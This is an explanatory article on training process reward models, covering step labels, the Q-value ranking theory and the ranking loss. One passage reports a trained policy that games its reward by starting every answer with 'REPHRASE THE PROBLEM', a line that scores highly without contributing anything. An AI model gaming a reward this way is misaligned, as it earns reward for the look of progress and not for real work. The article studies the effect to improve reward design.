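# The Process Q-value Model (PQM): training process reward models by ranking reasoning steps

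## How the steps of a solution get labels and scores

A process reward model (PRM) reads a worked solution to a problem, usually in mathematics, and gives each step a score. Researchers use the scores to choose among solutions that a language model has written, or to guide the search for a solution while the model is still writing. Li and Li introduced the Process Q-value Model (PQM), a method for training PRMs, in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024). Earlier methods trained a PRM to judge each step right or wrong on its own, whereas PQM trains it to rank the steps of a solution by the chance of still reaching the right answer after each one. Both approaches use training solutions in which every step has a label.

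### A solution that goes wrong midway

Li and Li give a solution to the question "Find all values of $x$ that satisfy $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$", whose correct answer is 5. The last column shows scores from a PRM trained in the older way, which are estimated probabilities.

| Step | What the solution does | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtracts 4: $x - 4 = \sqrt{11-2x}$ | 0.916 |
| 2 | Squares both sides | 0.882 |
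| 3 | Simplifies: $x^2 - 8x + 16 = 11 - 2x$ | 0.848 |
| 4 | Subtracts 11: $x^2 - 8x + 5 = 2x$ | 0.628 |
| 5 | Subtracts $2x$: $x^2 - 10x + 5 = 0$ | 0.584 |
| 6 | Factors: $(x-5)(x-1) = 0$ | 0.489 |
| 7 | Answers "5 and 1" | 0.399 |

Step 4 is the first error, because the right-hand side should be $-2x$. Step 5 follows from step 4. Step 6 is wrong again, since $x^2 - 10x + 5$ does not factor that way, but it happens to give the factors of the correct equation, $x^2 - 6x + 5 = 0$. Step 7 then keeps the root 1, which does not satisfy the original equation.

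The policy model is the language model that writes the solutions, in this case Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution and is trained on whether the final answer is right. These labels are easy to produce because a program can check final answers, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same label as a sound one. Li and Li's ORM gave this solution 0.475, close to even odds. The PRM's scores fall gradually after the error. Step 4 still gets 0.628, and a cut-off of 0.5 would place the first error at step 6.

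The usual test of a scorer is best-of-n. The policy model writes n solutions to a question, the scorer picks one, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The n solutions often include a correct one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. At least one of the eight was right for 92.0% of the problems, while the most common answer was right for 87.1%.

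Comparing whole solutions requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one. Li and Li follow earlier work in using the lowest step score, on the view that one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. The solution above therefore scores 0.399, and it wins a best-of-n comparison only if every other solution has a step that scores below 0.399.

### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced PRM800K, the first large set of step labels, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). OpenAI paid people to read solutions and mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and makes progress. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress, or is subtly misleading. A negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

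A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers favoured for labelling those that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current best PRM, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

Labelling stops at the first negative step. A labeller given the solution above would approve steps 1 to 3, reject step 4 and not judge steps 5 to 7. This keeps labelling costs down and makes the comparison with outcome labels simple, since step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution.

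In the main experiment, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems (the test set now known as MATH500), choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It beat both an ORM and majority voting. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which slightly penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference, giving 77.6%. The PRM and ORM were hard to compare directly because the ORM had been trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every training set size they tried.

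### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In December 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues released Math-Shepherd, a set of roughly 440,000 solutions whose step labels come from sampled rollouts. A rollout is a completion that a language model writes from a partial solution, to see whether it ends in the right answer. Li and Li, who train PQM on Math-Shepherd, describe the basic procedure. A step is labeled correct if any of its rollouts reaches the known answer, and wrong if none does. Every step after the first wrong one is automatically labeled wrong.

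Suppose, for illustration, that a labelling program draws eight rollouts per step for the solution above.

- After step 1, five of the eight end in the answer 5. The program labels step 1 correct.
- After steps 2 and 3, six of the eight do so each time. Both get the label correct.
- After step 4, all eight inherit the slip and miss. Step 4 gets the label wrong.
- Steps 5, 6 and 7 get the label wrong without any sampling.

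That makes 32 rollouts for one short solution. The last three labels are the least trustworthy because they are untested, and step 5 is a valid deduction from the line before it. PQM's loss function partly accounts for this.

One success in eight rollouts is a lenient standard for labeling a step correct. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter standards, from more than one success in eight up to nearly all, and the resulting PRMs got worse as the standard got stricter. They also tried soft labels, which record the share of successful rollouts instead of a yes or no. The two kinds of label did about equally well on unfiltered data, but the yes-or-no labels did clearly better after the researchers removed doubtful solutions.

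### What the two kinds of label measure

Human labels in PRM800K record whether a step is valid, while rollout labels record whether a particular language model could still reach the correct answer from that step. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, and call a scorer of the second kind a value model because it estimates future success. PQM uses this chance of success, which it expresses as a Q-value, so it depends on how well a handful of rollouts measures that chance. Its usefulness for finding mistakes also depends on how well the chance of success indicates whether a step is valid.

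The stand-in can mislabel a step in two ways. A rollout may correct an earlier mistake, or cancel it by luck as step 6 nearly did, so the mistaken step is labeled correct. Or the policy model may be too weak to finish a hard problem, so every rollout from a correct step fails and the step is labeled wrong.

Sampling more rollouts makes valid steps less likely to be labeled wrong, but makes mistakes more likely to be labeled correct. Suppose each rollout from a step succeeds with probability 0.1, and the step is labeled correct if at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, the chance of that is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. The label is therefore false about 43% of the time if the step is valid, and about 57% of the time if the step is a mistake that rollouts occasionally repair. With 32 rollouts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 97%, so the label is false about 3% of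 the time for the valid step and about 97% of the time for the mistake.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of each kind in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, using scores from a PRM they trained on rollout labels. One solution looks for the prime factors of 10101 and treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The PRM gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the PRM gave a correct conversion of a base-3 number to 23 only 40.3.

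They also compared the labels with human labels from PRM800K. With eight rollouts per step, agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% of steps across seven policy models. These overall rates don't separate disagreements caused by repaired mistakes from those caused by failed rollouts, but they are low. If the test steps have the same balance of correct and incorrect steps as PRM800K as a whole, labelling every step correct would agree with the human labellers more often.

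To test how such labels affect the finished PRM, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter backbone (the language model from which a scorer starts) on labels from different sources. They evaluated the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark where the task is to identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. A PRM gets a high F1 score only if it both finds errors and avoids flagging them in correct solutions.

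| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge, on the same 860,000 | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the best comparison because only the labels differ. The first and last rows also differ in their problems and in the source of their solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located 4.0% of the errors and accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions. The PRM trained on the newer rollouts located 12.1% of the errors but wrongly flagged almost half of the correct solutions. The four PRMs had similar best-of-8 scores, which ranked them in a different order.

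The best way to compute a solution's score also depends on what the step labels mean. When a step score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last step's score already reflects all the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score picked better solutions than using the lowest score or the product for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but worse ones for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Li and Li's lowest-step rule may therefore not be best for models trained on Math-Shepherd.

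### Step labels in 2025 and 2026

Both datasets from 2023 are still used for training and comparison, but newer methods rarely rely on rollouts alone. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues labeled each solution twice, once using rollouts and once using a large language model prompted to check the steps. They kept only the solutions for which both methods located the error in the same place, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the language model's labels, and far better than one trained on the full set with rollout labels.

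Xie and colleagues use a language model judge more narrowly, to check only the rollouts that reach the right answer. If a rollout got there by revising the step under test, it counts as a failure for that step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The check catches some hidden mistakes, but it doesn't correct the labels of good steps whose rollouts all fail. To fix those, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels, replace each label that differs sharply from the PRM's score with that score, and train again. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training.

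It is unclear how to treat steps from which only one or two rollouts reach the correct answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of PRMs that also handle images, finds that such steps behave in training like wrong steps mislabeled as correct. That seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a stricter threshold does harm. Both may be true, because a stricter threshold labels more of the mistakes as wrong but does the same to valid steps on hard problems.

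Lee, Hong and Lee avoid most of the sampling in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (April 2026). They compute how much a step raises a language model's log-probability for the right answer, and subtract the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. In the example, a good step would shift probability towards "5" and away from "5 and 1". Labelling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than with rollouts, and average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 27.7 to 34.6. But the label is still based on the answer, and a step can make the right answer more probable without being valid.

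### The classification loss

Lee and colleagues turn their labels into numbers between 0 and 1 and train with binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual loss for PRMs before PQM and still a common one. For a solution of $H$ steps, let $c_i$ be 1 if step $i$ has the label correct and 0 if it has the label wrong, and let $p_i$ be the PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\bigl[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

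Each correct step adds $-\log p_i$ to a sum, and each wrong step adds $-\log(1-p_i)$. The loss is this sum divided by the number of steps. With the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the scores in the first table give a loss of 0.49. Step 3 adds 0.16 to the sum, and step 4 adds the most, 0.99.

Li and Li object that this loss treats the steps independently and ignores how they affect one another. This is true of the loss, which adds up seven separate terms, none of which compares the score of step 4 with that of step 3. A sharp drop in score at the error affects the loss only through each score's distance from its own label. The objection would not apply to the PRM itself, which takes the question and all the earlier steps as input when it scores step 4, and uses the same network weights to produce all seven scores.

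BCE can still learn an order among steps, even though its loss has a separate term for each one. Given enough data, it pushes each score towards the share of similar steps that are labelled correct, and that share can differ between early and late steps. The objection that BCE ignores order is stronger for yes-or-no labels on a single solution. Steps 1 to 3 all have the target 1 and steps 4 to 7 all have the target 0, so the labels don't show that step 3 is closer to the answer than step 1.

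## Why correct steps should score higher and higher, and wrong steps lower and lower

Li and Li argue that later correct steps should score higher than earlier ones, and later wrong steps lower, even though yes-or-no labels don't distinguish earlier steps from later ones. A solution that is still correct after three steps is more likely to end in the right answer than it was after one, because it has fewer steps left in which to go wrong. A wrong solution becomes less likely to end in the right answer as it continues, because fewer steps remain in which to recover. Li and Li use this intuition to rank all the steps in a solution, under an assumption about the model that finishes it.

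### Writing a solution as a decision process

Li and Li treat writing a solution as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning for a series of choices. The state is the question $x$ together with the steps written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next step, and the policy $\pi$ gives each possible next step a probability. Transitions between states are deterministic, because adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of step.

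The Q-value of step $t$ is

$$Q_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches the right answer when it continues the solution from step $t$. The formula converts that probability into log-odds, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.05 becomes −2.94. Most work on reinforcement learning uses "Q-value" for the expected reward itself, which here would be the plain probability. The two versions rank steps identically, because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. Probabilities are easier to read, so most of the working below uses them.

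A Q-value depends on both the steps already written and the policy that finishes the solution, so the same partial solution has a higher Q-value under a strong policy than under a weak one. Li and Li's theory concerns an "ideal optimal policy", written $\pi^*$.

### The assumption, with an example

Assumption 3.1 has two parts. From a correct state, $\pi^*$ is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. It is also more likely to reach the right answer from a correct state than from a wrong one. Li and Li present the second part as a consequence of the first, but it follows only if correct states also lead to correct steps more often than wrong states do. A policy that reliably avoided errors but corrected them even more reliably would satisfy the first part and fail the second.

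Suppose every solution has four steps. From a correct state, the next step is correct with probability 0.9. From a wrong state, the next step is correct with probability 0.05. A solution succeeds if it is correct after step 4. Working backwards, we find that the chance of success is 0.9 after a correct step 3. After a correct step 2, it is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$, where the second term covers an error at step 3 that step 4 repairs.

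| | Before any step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability after a correct step | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Success probability after a wrong step | – | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Q-value after a correct step | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.48 | 2.20 | $+\infty$ |
| Q-value after a wrong step | – | −1.91 | −2.28 | −2.94 | $-\infty$ |

The first column belongs to the question alone, before the policy has written anything.

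### From one equation to a full ranking

The proof rests on a single factorisation. Take two positions $n < m$. Let $g_t$ be the success probability when the solution is correct at step $t$, and $b_t$ the success probability when it is wrong there. A solution that is correct at $n$ will be either correct or wrong by $m$. If $\kappa$ is the probability that it is correct, then

$$g_n = \kappa\, g_m + (1-\kappa)\, b_m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_m - g_n = (1-\kappa)(g_m - b_m).$$

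Under Assumption 3.1, $g_m - b_m$ is positive, so the later correct step has the higher success probability. From step 1 to step 2 of the example, the probability rises by $0.1 \times (0.815 - 0.093)$, or about 0.072.

The same reasoning applies to wrong steps. If $\rho$ is the probability that a solution wrong at $n$ has recovered by $m$, then $b_n - b_m = \rho\,(g_m - b_m)$. This is also positive, so the later wrong step has the lower success probability. These two results make up Lemma 3.3.

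Lemma 3.4 compares the first correct step and the first wrong step with the starting point. In the example, a correct first step raises the success probability from 0.681 to 0.743, a gain of 0.061. A wrong first step lowers it by 0.553, nine times as much, because the policy writes a correct step nine times as often as a wrong one. An error removes most of the chance of success, while a correct step adds little because it was already likely.

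Theorem 3.5 joins these results into one ranking. Let the correct steps of a solution stand at positions $i_1 < \dots < i_k$ and the wrong ones at $j_1 < \dots < j_l$, and let $Q_0$ be the value before any step. Then

$$Q_{j_l} < \dots < Q_{j_2} < Q_{j_1} \ll Q_0 < Q_{i_1} < Q_{i_2} < \dots < Q_{i_k}.$$

In a four-step solution with its first error at step 3, the probability of success starts at 0.681, rises to 0.743 and then 0.815 over the two correct steps, and falls to 0.050 at step 3 and 0 at step 4. The scores from the classification-trained PRM in the earlier seven-step example break this pattern by falling from 0.916 to 0.848 over three correct steps. Li and Li cite this as a fault of classification training.

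The central gap is narrower when more steps remain. In the example, the success probabilities after a correct and a wrong step at the same position differ by 0.85 raised to the number of steps left. If solutions had 20 steps and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability of success would be 0.364 after a correct first step and 0.318 after a wrong one. The correct step would still rank higher, but an early error would lower the probability only slightly.

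Lemma 3.6 describes when the classification loss, BCE, estimates the same quantity. If correct states almost always lead to correct steps and wrong states almost never recover, the success probability approaches 1 after every correct step and 0 after every wrong one. These are the targets that yes-or-no labels supply. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.05, a four-step solution has a success probability of 0.971 after a correct first step and 0.029 after a wrong one. Li and Li conclude that classification is a special case of their framework. The condition matters only for yes-or-no labels. If the target is the share of successful rollouts, BCE estimates the success probability even when the policy doesn't meet the condition.

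### Limits of the argument

The three points below are an independent analysis of the proof and do not come from Li and Li's paper.

The ascending order requires a policy that makes mistakes, so $\pi^*$ can't be optimal in the usual sense. An optimal policy always chooses a next step with the highest available chance of success. The process is deterministic and only the final answer counts, so the chance of success before a step already equals the chance after the best possible step. A good step leaves that chance unchanged, a bad one lowers it, and no step can raise it. The factorisation gives the same result, since a policy that never makes mistakes has $\kappa = 1$ and the rise between correct steps is zero. In free-form text, an optimal policy with enough room could also recover from almost any error by starting again, so wrong steps would have a success probability near 1 too.

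Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe this effect in *Rewarding Progress* for policies that are very strong but not perfect. They consider a policy that draws $K$ completions and keeps a correct one if there is one, which raises a success probability of $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. With $K = 32$, the success probability after a wrong first step in the four-step example rises from 0.129 to 0.988, almost the same as after a correct first step. The theorem therefore fits a policy that is capable but often fails to recover from a wrong step.

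The second limit is that the order in Theorem 3.5 holds on average, and an individual solution can break it. The proof treats all correct states at a given position as one class with one success probability, but some valid steps don't help solve the problem. Suppose three-quarters of the correct second steps in the example lead to success with probability 0.9, and the other quarter, which are unhelpful, with probability 0.56. The average is still 0.815, but when a solution takes one of the unhelpful steps, its success probability falls from 0.743 to 0.56 without an error. A step that only restates the problem may leave the value unchanged.

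*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) contains a related result about reward models trained to give a meaningful score at every word fragment of a response. If each score equals the expected final reward, the scores form a martingale, which means that the average of the possible next scores equals the current score. Scores can therefore rise on average after correct steps only if they fall after wrong ones.

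The advantage of a step is its value minus the average value of the steps that the policy might have written instead. Li and Li write it as $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$. This identity holds for success probabilities, because the probability before a step is the average of the probabilities after it. It fails for log-odds, because the average of several log-odds is generally not the log-odds of the average probability. After two correct steps in the example, the Q-value is 1.48, but the average Q-value after the next step is $0.9 \times 2.20 + 0.1 \times (-2.94) = 1.68$. Before the last step, the average is undefined because it mixes $+\infty$ with $-\infty$. This doesn't affect the ranking, which uses only the order of the Q-values, but it matters if the differences are used as rewards.

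### Li and Li's check of the theory

Li and Li tested the assumption and the theorem on 256 solutions from Math-Step-DPO-10K, a dataset of mathematics solutions. Half were correct and half incorrect, and each had more than six steps. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a substitute for $\pi^*$ to generate 32 completions from every step. The estimated probability of success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. It rose along the correct steps and was generally lower for later wrong steps than for earlier ones.

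To test the first part of Assumption 3.1, they also needed to know whether each next step was correct, so they labelled these steps with rollouts from a smaller model, Qwen2-Math-Instruct-7B. They used only the data after the fifth step, because the model was more likely to repair an error earlier in a solution and so hide it. Correct states led to correct next steps more often than wrong states did, as the assumption requires.

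These results support the order on average, but they can't show that it holds within each solution. With 32 completions, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the rise from step 1 to step 2 in the four-step example. The labelling may also have biased the results toward the theory, because rollout labels measure success. Li and Li also counted every state in a rejected solution as wrong. If some of the early states were correct, the chance of success would fall along those solutions even without the effect in Lemma 3.3.

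### Q-values as training rewards

Li and Li use PQM's scores to choose and search for solutions. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy model to write solutions that get higher rewards. A score that ranks steps well may still be a bad reward, because the usual objective adds up the rewards over a whole solution.

Li and Li's own lemmas support using the advantage rather than the Q-value as a reward. Lemma 3.1, a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, concerns assigning a number $\Phi$ to every state and adding the change in $\Phi$ over each step to that step's reward. Along a solution, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same if all finished solutions have the same $\Phi$. Lemma 3.2 uses this to show that the advantage function of the optimal policy can replace the original reward. Under a truly optimal policy, the advantage is zero for the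 best steps and negative for all others.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ can be used as the reward for training. Their proof uses the standard identity that the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages over the steps a policy $\pi$ takes equals the expected true reward of $\pi$ minus that of $\mu$. Since $\mu$'s expected reward doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest expected total advantage also has the highest expected true reward. The trained policy is still close to optimal if the learned reward is close to the advantage function, training comes close to maximising that learned reward, and the data cover the situations the policy meets.

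They also prove that the Q-function of a policy can fail as a reward, using a task with two moves. The first move leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second move earns 1 or 0 in state b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in state c. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. The reference policy $\mu$ goes to b but would make the worse second move in either state, so its Q-value is 0 for moving to b and 1/2 for moving to c. The table gives the totals when the learner makes the better second move.

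| First move | True reward | Total of $\mu$'s Q-values | Total of $\mu$'s advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of the Q-values goes to c and loses 1/3 of a point. The Q-values include the value of state c twice, at the first move and again at the second, while the advantage of the second move includes only its improvement over what $\mu$ would have done. This failure depends on $\mu$ playing badly. Q-values from the optimal policy would total 2 for b and 4/3 for c, so the learner would choose b. But the models that supply rollout labels also make mistakes.

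Setlur and colleagues reached a similar design from practical problems. They reward each step for progress, meaning the change in success probability that it causes. They measure progress under a separate "prover" policy $\mu$, and add it to the success probability under the policy $\pi$ that they are training:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t), \qquad A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

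Here $s_t$ is the state before step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. $Q$ is the plain success probability, so the identity holds, though it fails for log-odds.

When trained with the Q-value $Q^{\mu}$ in place of the advantage $A^{\mu}$, the model learned to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Similar behaviour appeared in several training runs. A strong prover can solve the problem before or after such a line, so the line has a high Q-value but an advantage near zero.

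This failure has a different cause from the one in Jia and colleagues' example. In Setlur and colleagues' method, the prover's reward for a step affects only the update for that step. $Q^{\mu}$ and $A^{\mu}$ differ by the same amount for every possible next step, so they would give identical updates if the averages over those steps were exact. Real training samples only some of the steps, and using the advantage makes the updates less noisy. In Jia and colleagues' example, the Q-values mislead even a learner that optimises perfectly.

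The advantage function of any policy has the right optimum, but some provers give a much more useful training signal than others. A very weak prover fails from almost every state and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, so both give advantages near zero. Using $\pi$ as its own prover adds nothing to training on final answers alone. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with Google's Gemma models, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter policy. Training with progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than training on outcomes alone, and reached a given accuracy with about one-sixth of the samples.

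Subtracting consecutive PQM scores is not enough to produce progress rewards. Converting the scores to probabilities first would restore the advantage identity only if they were accurate log-odds, which learning a ranking does not guarantee. Li and Li give PQM's scores for a correct solution to the equation in the seven-step example. The scores rise from −0.25 at step 1 to 0.16 at step 5, then drop to −0.44 when the solution lists the candidate roots and to −1.41 when it gives the right answer, 5. The last score corresponds to a success probability of 0.20, but the true probability is 1. Rewards based on the differences between scores would penalise the correct final step.

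Progress labels can also help when the PRM is only used to score finished solutions. Lee and colleagues trained one PRM on rollout success rates and another on Setlur and colleagues' combined reward, using the same 80,000 solutions. The combined reward raised the score on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, from 38.8 to 49.6, and accuracy on MATH500 from 45.4% to 47.2%. How well the scores separated right from wrong hardly changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring progress, because the combined reward also drew on rollouts from a second model and required generating 2.4 times as many tokens.

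## The ranking loss and its variants

To train a scorer on the order in Theorem 3.5, Li and Li start from the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of draws, first of the top item from the whole set, then of the runner-up from the remaining items, and so on. At each draw, the chance of drawing an item with score $s$ is proportional to $e^s$. If three items score 2, 1 and 0, the chance of drawing them in that order is $0.665 \times 0.731$, or about 0.49. With two items, the model reduces to the formula that the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives for training a reward model on pairs of answers.

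The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the known ranking, so it falls as the scores of higher-ranked items rise relative to those of lower-ranked ones.

### From the theorem to a loss

The plain Plackett–Luce loss treats a gap between two neighbouring correct steps the same as a gap between a correct step and a wrong one, though the theory predicts that the second is much larger. Li and Li therefore add a constant, the margin $\zeta$, to the score of every wrong step inside the loss. A wrong step must then score more than $\zeta$ below a correct one to count as lower.

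As in Theorem 3.5, $i$ marks the positions of the $k$ correct steps and $j$ those of the $l$ wrong ones, but $Q$ is now the scorer's output. The version that covers the whole theorem is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{H}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{l}\log\frac{e^{Q_{j_t}}}{\sum_{q=1}^{t}e^{Q_{j_q}}}+\sum_{t=0}^{k}\log\frac{e^{Q_{i_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{i_q}}+\sum_{q=1}^{l}e^{Q_{j_q}+\zeta}}\right].$$

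The second sum has one term for each correct step, plus one for the starting point, $i_0 = 0$. Each fraction compares a step with the starting point, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps. The denominator leaves out later correct steps because they rank higher and the model has already drawn them.

The first sum ranks the wrong steps against each other, but the printed formula seems to reverse their order. Its first term shrinks as the Q-value of the second wrong step rises above that of the first, while Theorem 3.5 ranks the second step lower. Summing from $t$ to $l$ in the denominator, with $t$ running from 1 to $l-1$, would give the theorem's order. The reversal may be only a misprint.

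Li and Li train PQM with a shorter version, the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\log\frac{e^{Q_{i_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{i_q}}+\sum_{q=1}^{l}e^{Q_{j_q}+\zeta}}.$$

The ranking loss leaves out the order among wrong steps, such as whether step 6 is worse than step 5, because Math-Shepherd's labels after the first error are untested. It still uses those labels, since every wrong step stays in the denominators and so has to score well below the correct ones.

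$Q_0$, the score before the first step, anchors the other scores. In the theory, it is high for an easy question and low for a hard one, but Li and Li set it to 0 for every question to simplify the computation. Without a fixed value, adding the same number to every score in a solution would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss would not make scores comparable between solutions.

### A worked example

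Suppose a solution has two correct steps, which score 0.5 and 1.0, and one wrong step, and $\zeta = 4$. If the wrong step scores −2, it adds $e^{-2+4} = 7.39$ to each denominator. The anchor's term is then $-\log\frac{1}{1+7.39} = 2.13$. The table gives all three terms for this case and for a wrong step that scores −6.

| | Wrong step at −2 | Wrong step at −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor (0) | 2.13 | 0.13 |
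| First correct step (0.5) | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| Second correct step (1.0) | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Loss (sum divided by 2) | 2.74 | 0.68 |

In the first column, the wrong step already ranks last, 2 points below the anchor, but the loss is four times as high as in the second column. Without the margin, the first column's loss would also be 0.68. Most of that loss comes from the correct steps, because their scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 are close together and a wider spacing would make their order more probable. Even if the wrong step's score fell without limit, the loss would only drop to 0.58.

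The formula is undefined for a solution whose first step is wrong, because $k = 0$ makes the divisor zero while the anchor's term remains. Counting the anchor as a correct step would fix this by making the divisor $k+1$, and would change the two losses in the example to 1.83 and 0.45. Li and Li insert position 0 into their list of correct steps "for clarity", but they also say that the correct and wrong steps together number $H$, which leaves the anchor out. They don't say how the training code handles this case.

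### What happens when the loss changes

Li and Li compared versions of the loss on MATH500, using best-of-128 and solutions from three policy models: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. To save time they trained on the 390,000 Math-Shepherd solutions with fewer than 512 tokens (word fragments), out of 440,000. One of the versions keeps only the first error and drops the later wrong steps from the loss completely:

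$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\log\frac{e^{Q_{i_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{i_q}}+e^{Q_{j_1}+\zeta}}.$$

The table averages the accuracy, in percent, over the three policy models.

| Margin $\zeta$ | Ranking loss | Full loss | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 39.9 (doubtful) |
| 2 | 43.9 | 39.5 | 39.9 (doubtful) |
| 4 | 43.4 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 35.2 | 43.1 |
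| 16 | 37.7 | 38.3 | – |

In these tests, ranking the steps beat classification only when the loss also forced a wide margin between correct and wrong steps. With the margin $\zeta$ set to 0, the full loss is close to plain Plackett–Luce, and it picked a correct solution from Llama's samples 37.4% of the time, the same accuracy as a single random sample. The ranking loss at $\zeta = 0$ did better, but its average of 37.0% is below the 39.6% that Li and Li's BCE-trained scorer reached with the full training set.

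Too wide a gap also hurts accuracy. Li and Li suggest that at $\zeta = 16$, separating correct steps from wrong ones comes at the expense of ordering the correct ones. The formula is consistent with this, since $e^{16}$ is almost 9 million and wrong steps therefore dominate the denominators until their scores fall to about −16. Values between 2 and 8 give similar accuracy on average, though the best value varies with the policy model. For Llama's solutions, accuracy falls from 50.4% at $\zeta = 2$ to 46.0% at $\zeta = 8$, while for MuggleMath's it rises from 37.4% to 38.8%. Li and Li used 2 and 4 in their main experiments, and Windy0822 provides the trained scorers for both settings in *PQM*, a release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

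The ranking loss beat the full loss in 14 of the 15 pairings of margin and policy model. Li and Li take this as evidence that the labels after the first error are noisy. That is plausible, but if the training code followed the printed formula, the full loss trained the scorer to reverse the theorem's order, which could also explain the poor results. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

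Dropping the later wrong steps makes little difference to average accuracy at margins of 4 and 8, though at $\zeta = 8$ accuracy falls from 44.6% to 41.0% on MetaMath's solutions and rises from 46.0% to 50.8% on Llama's. With 500 questions, one accuracy figure near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so some of this is probably chance. Li and Li conclude that the later wrong steps are of limited use, which seems right. The results at the two smallest margins aren't usable evidence, because the paper prints the same 15 numbers for $\zeta = 0$ and $\zeta = 2$. Two separately trained scorers are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

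### The square-root example again

Li and Li give PQM's scores for the seven-step solution to $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, where the first error is in step 4. The last row converts each PQM score to a probability by inverting the log-odds formula.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE probability | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.399 |
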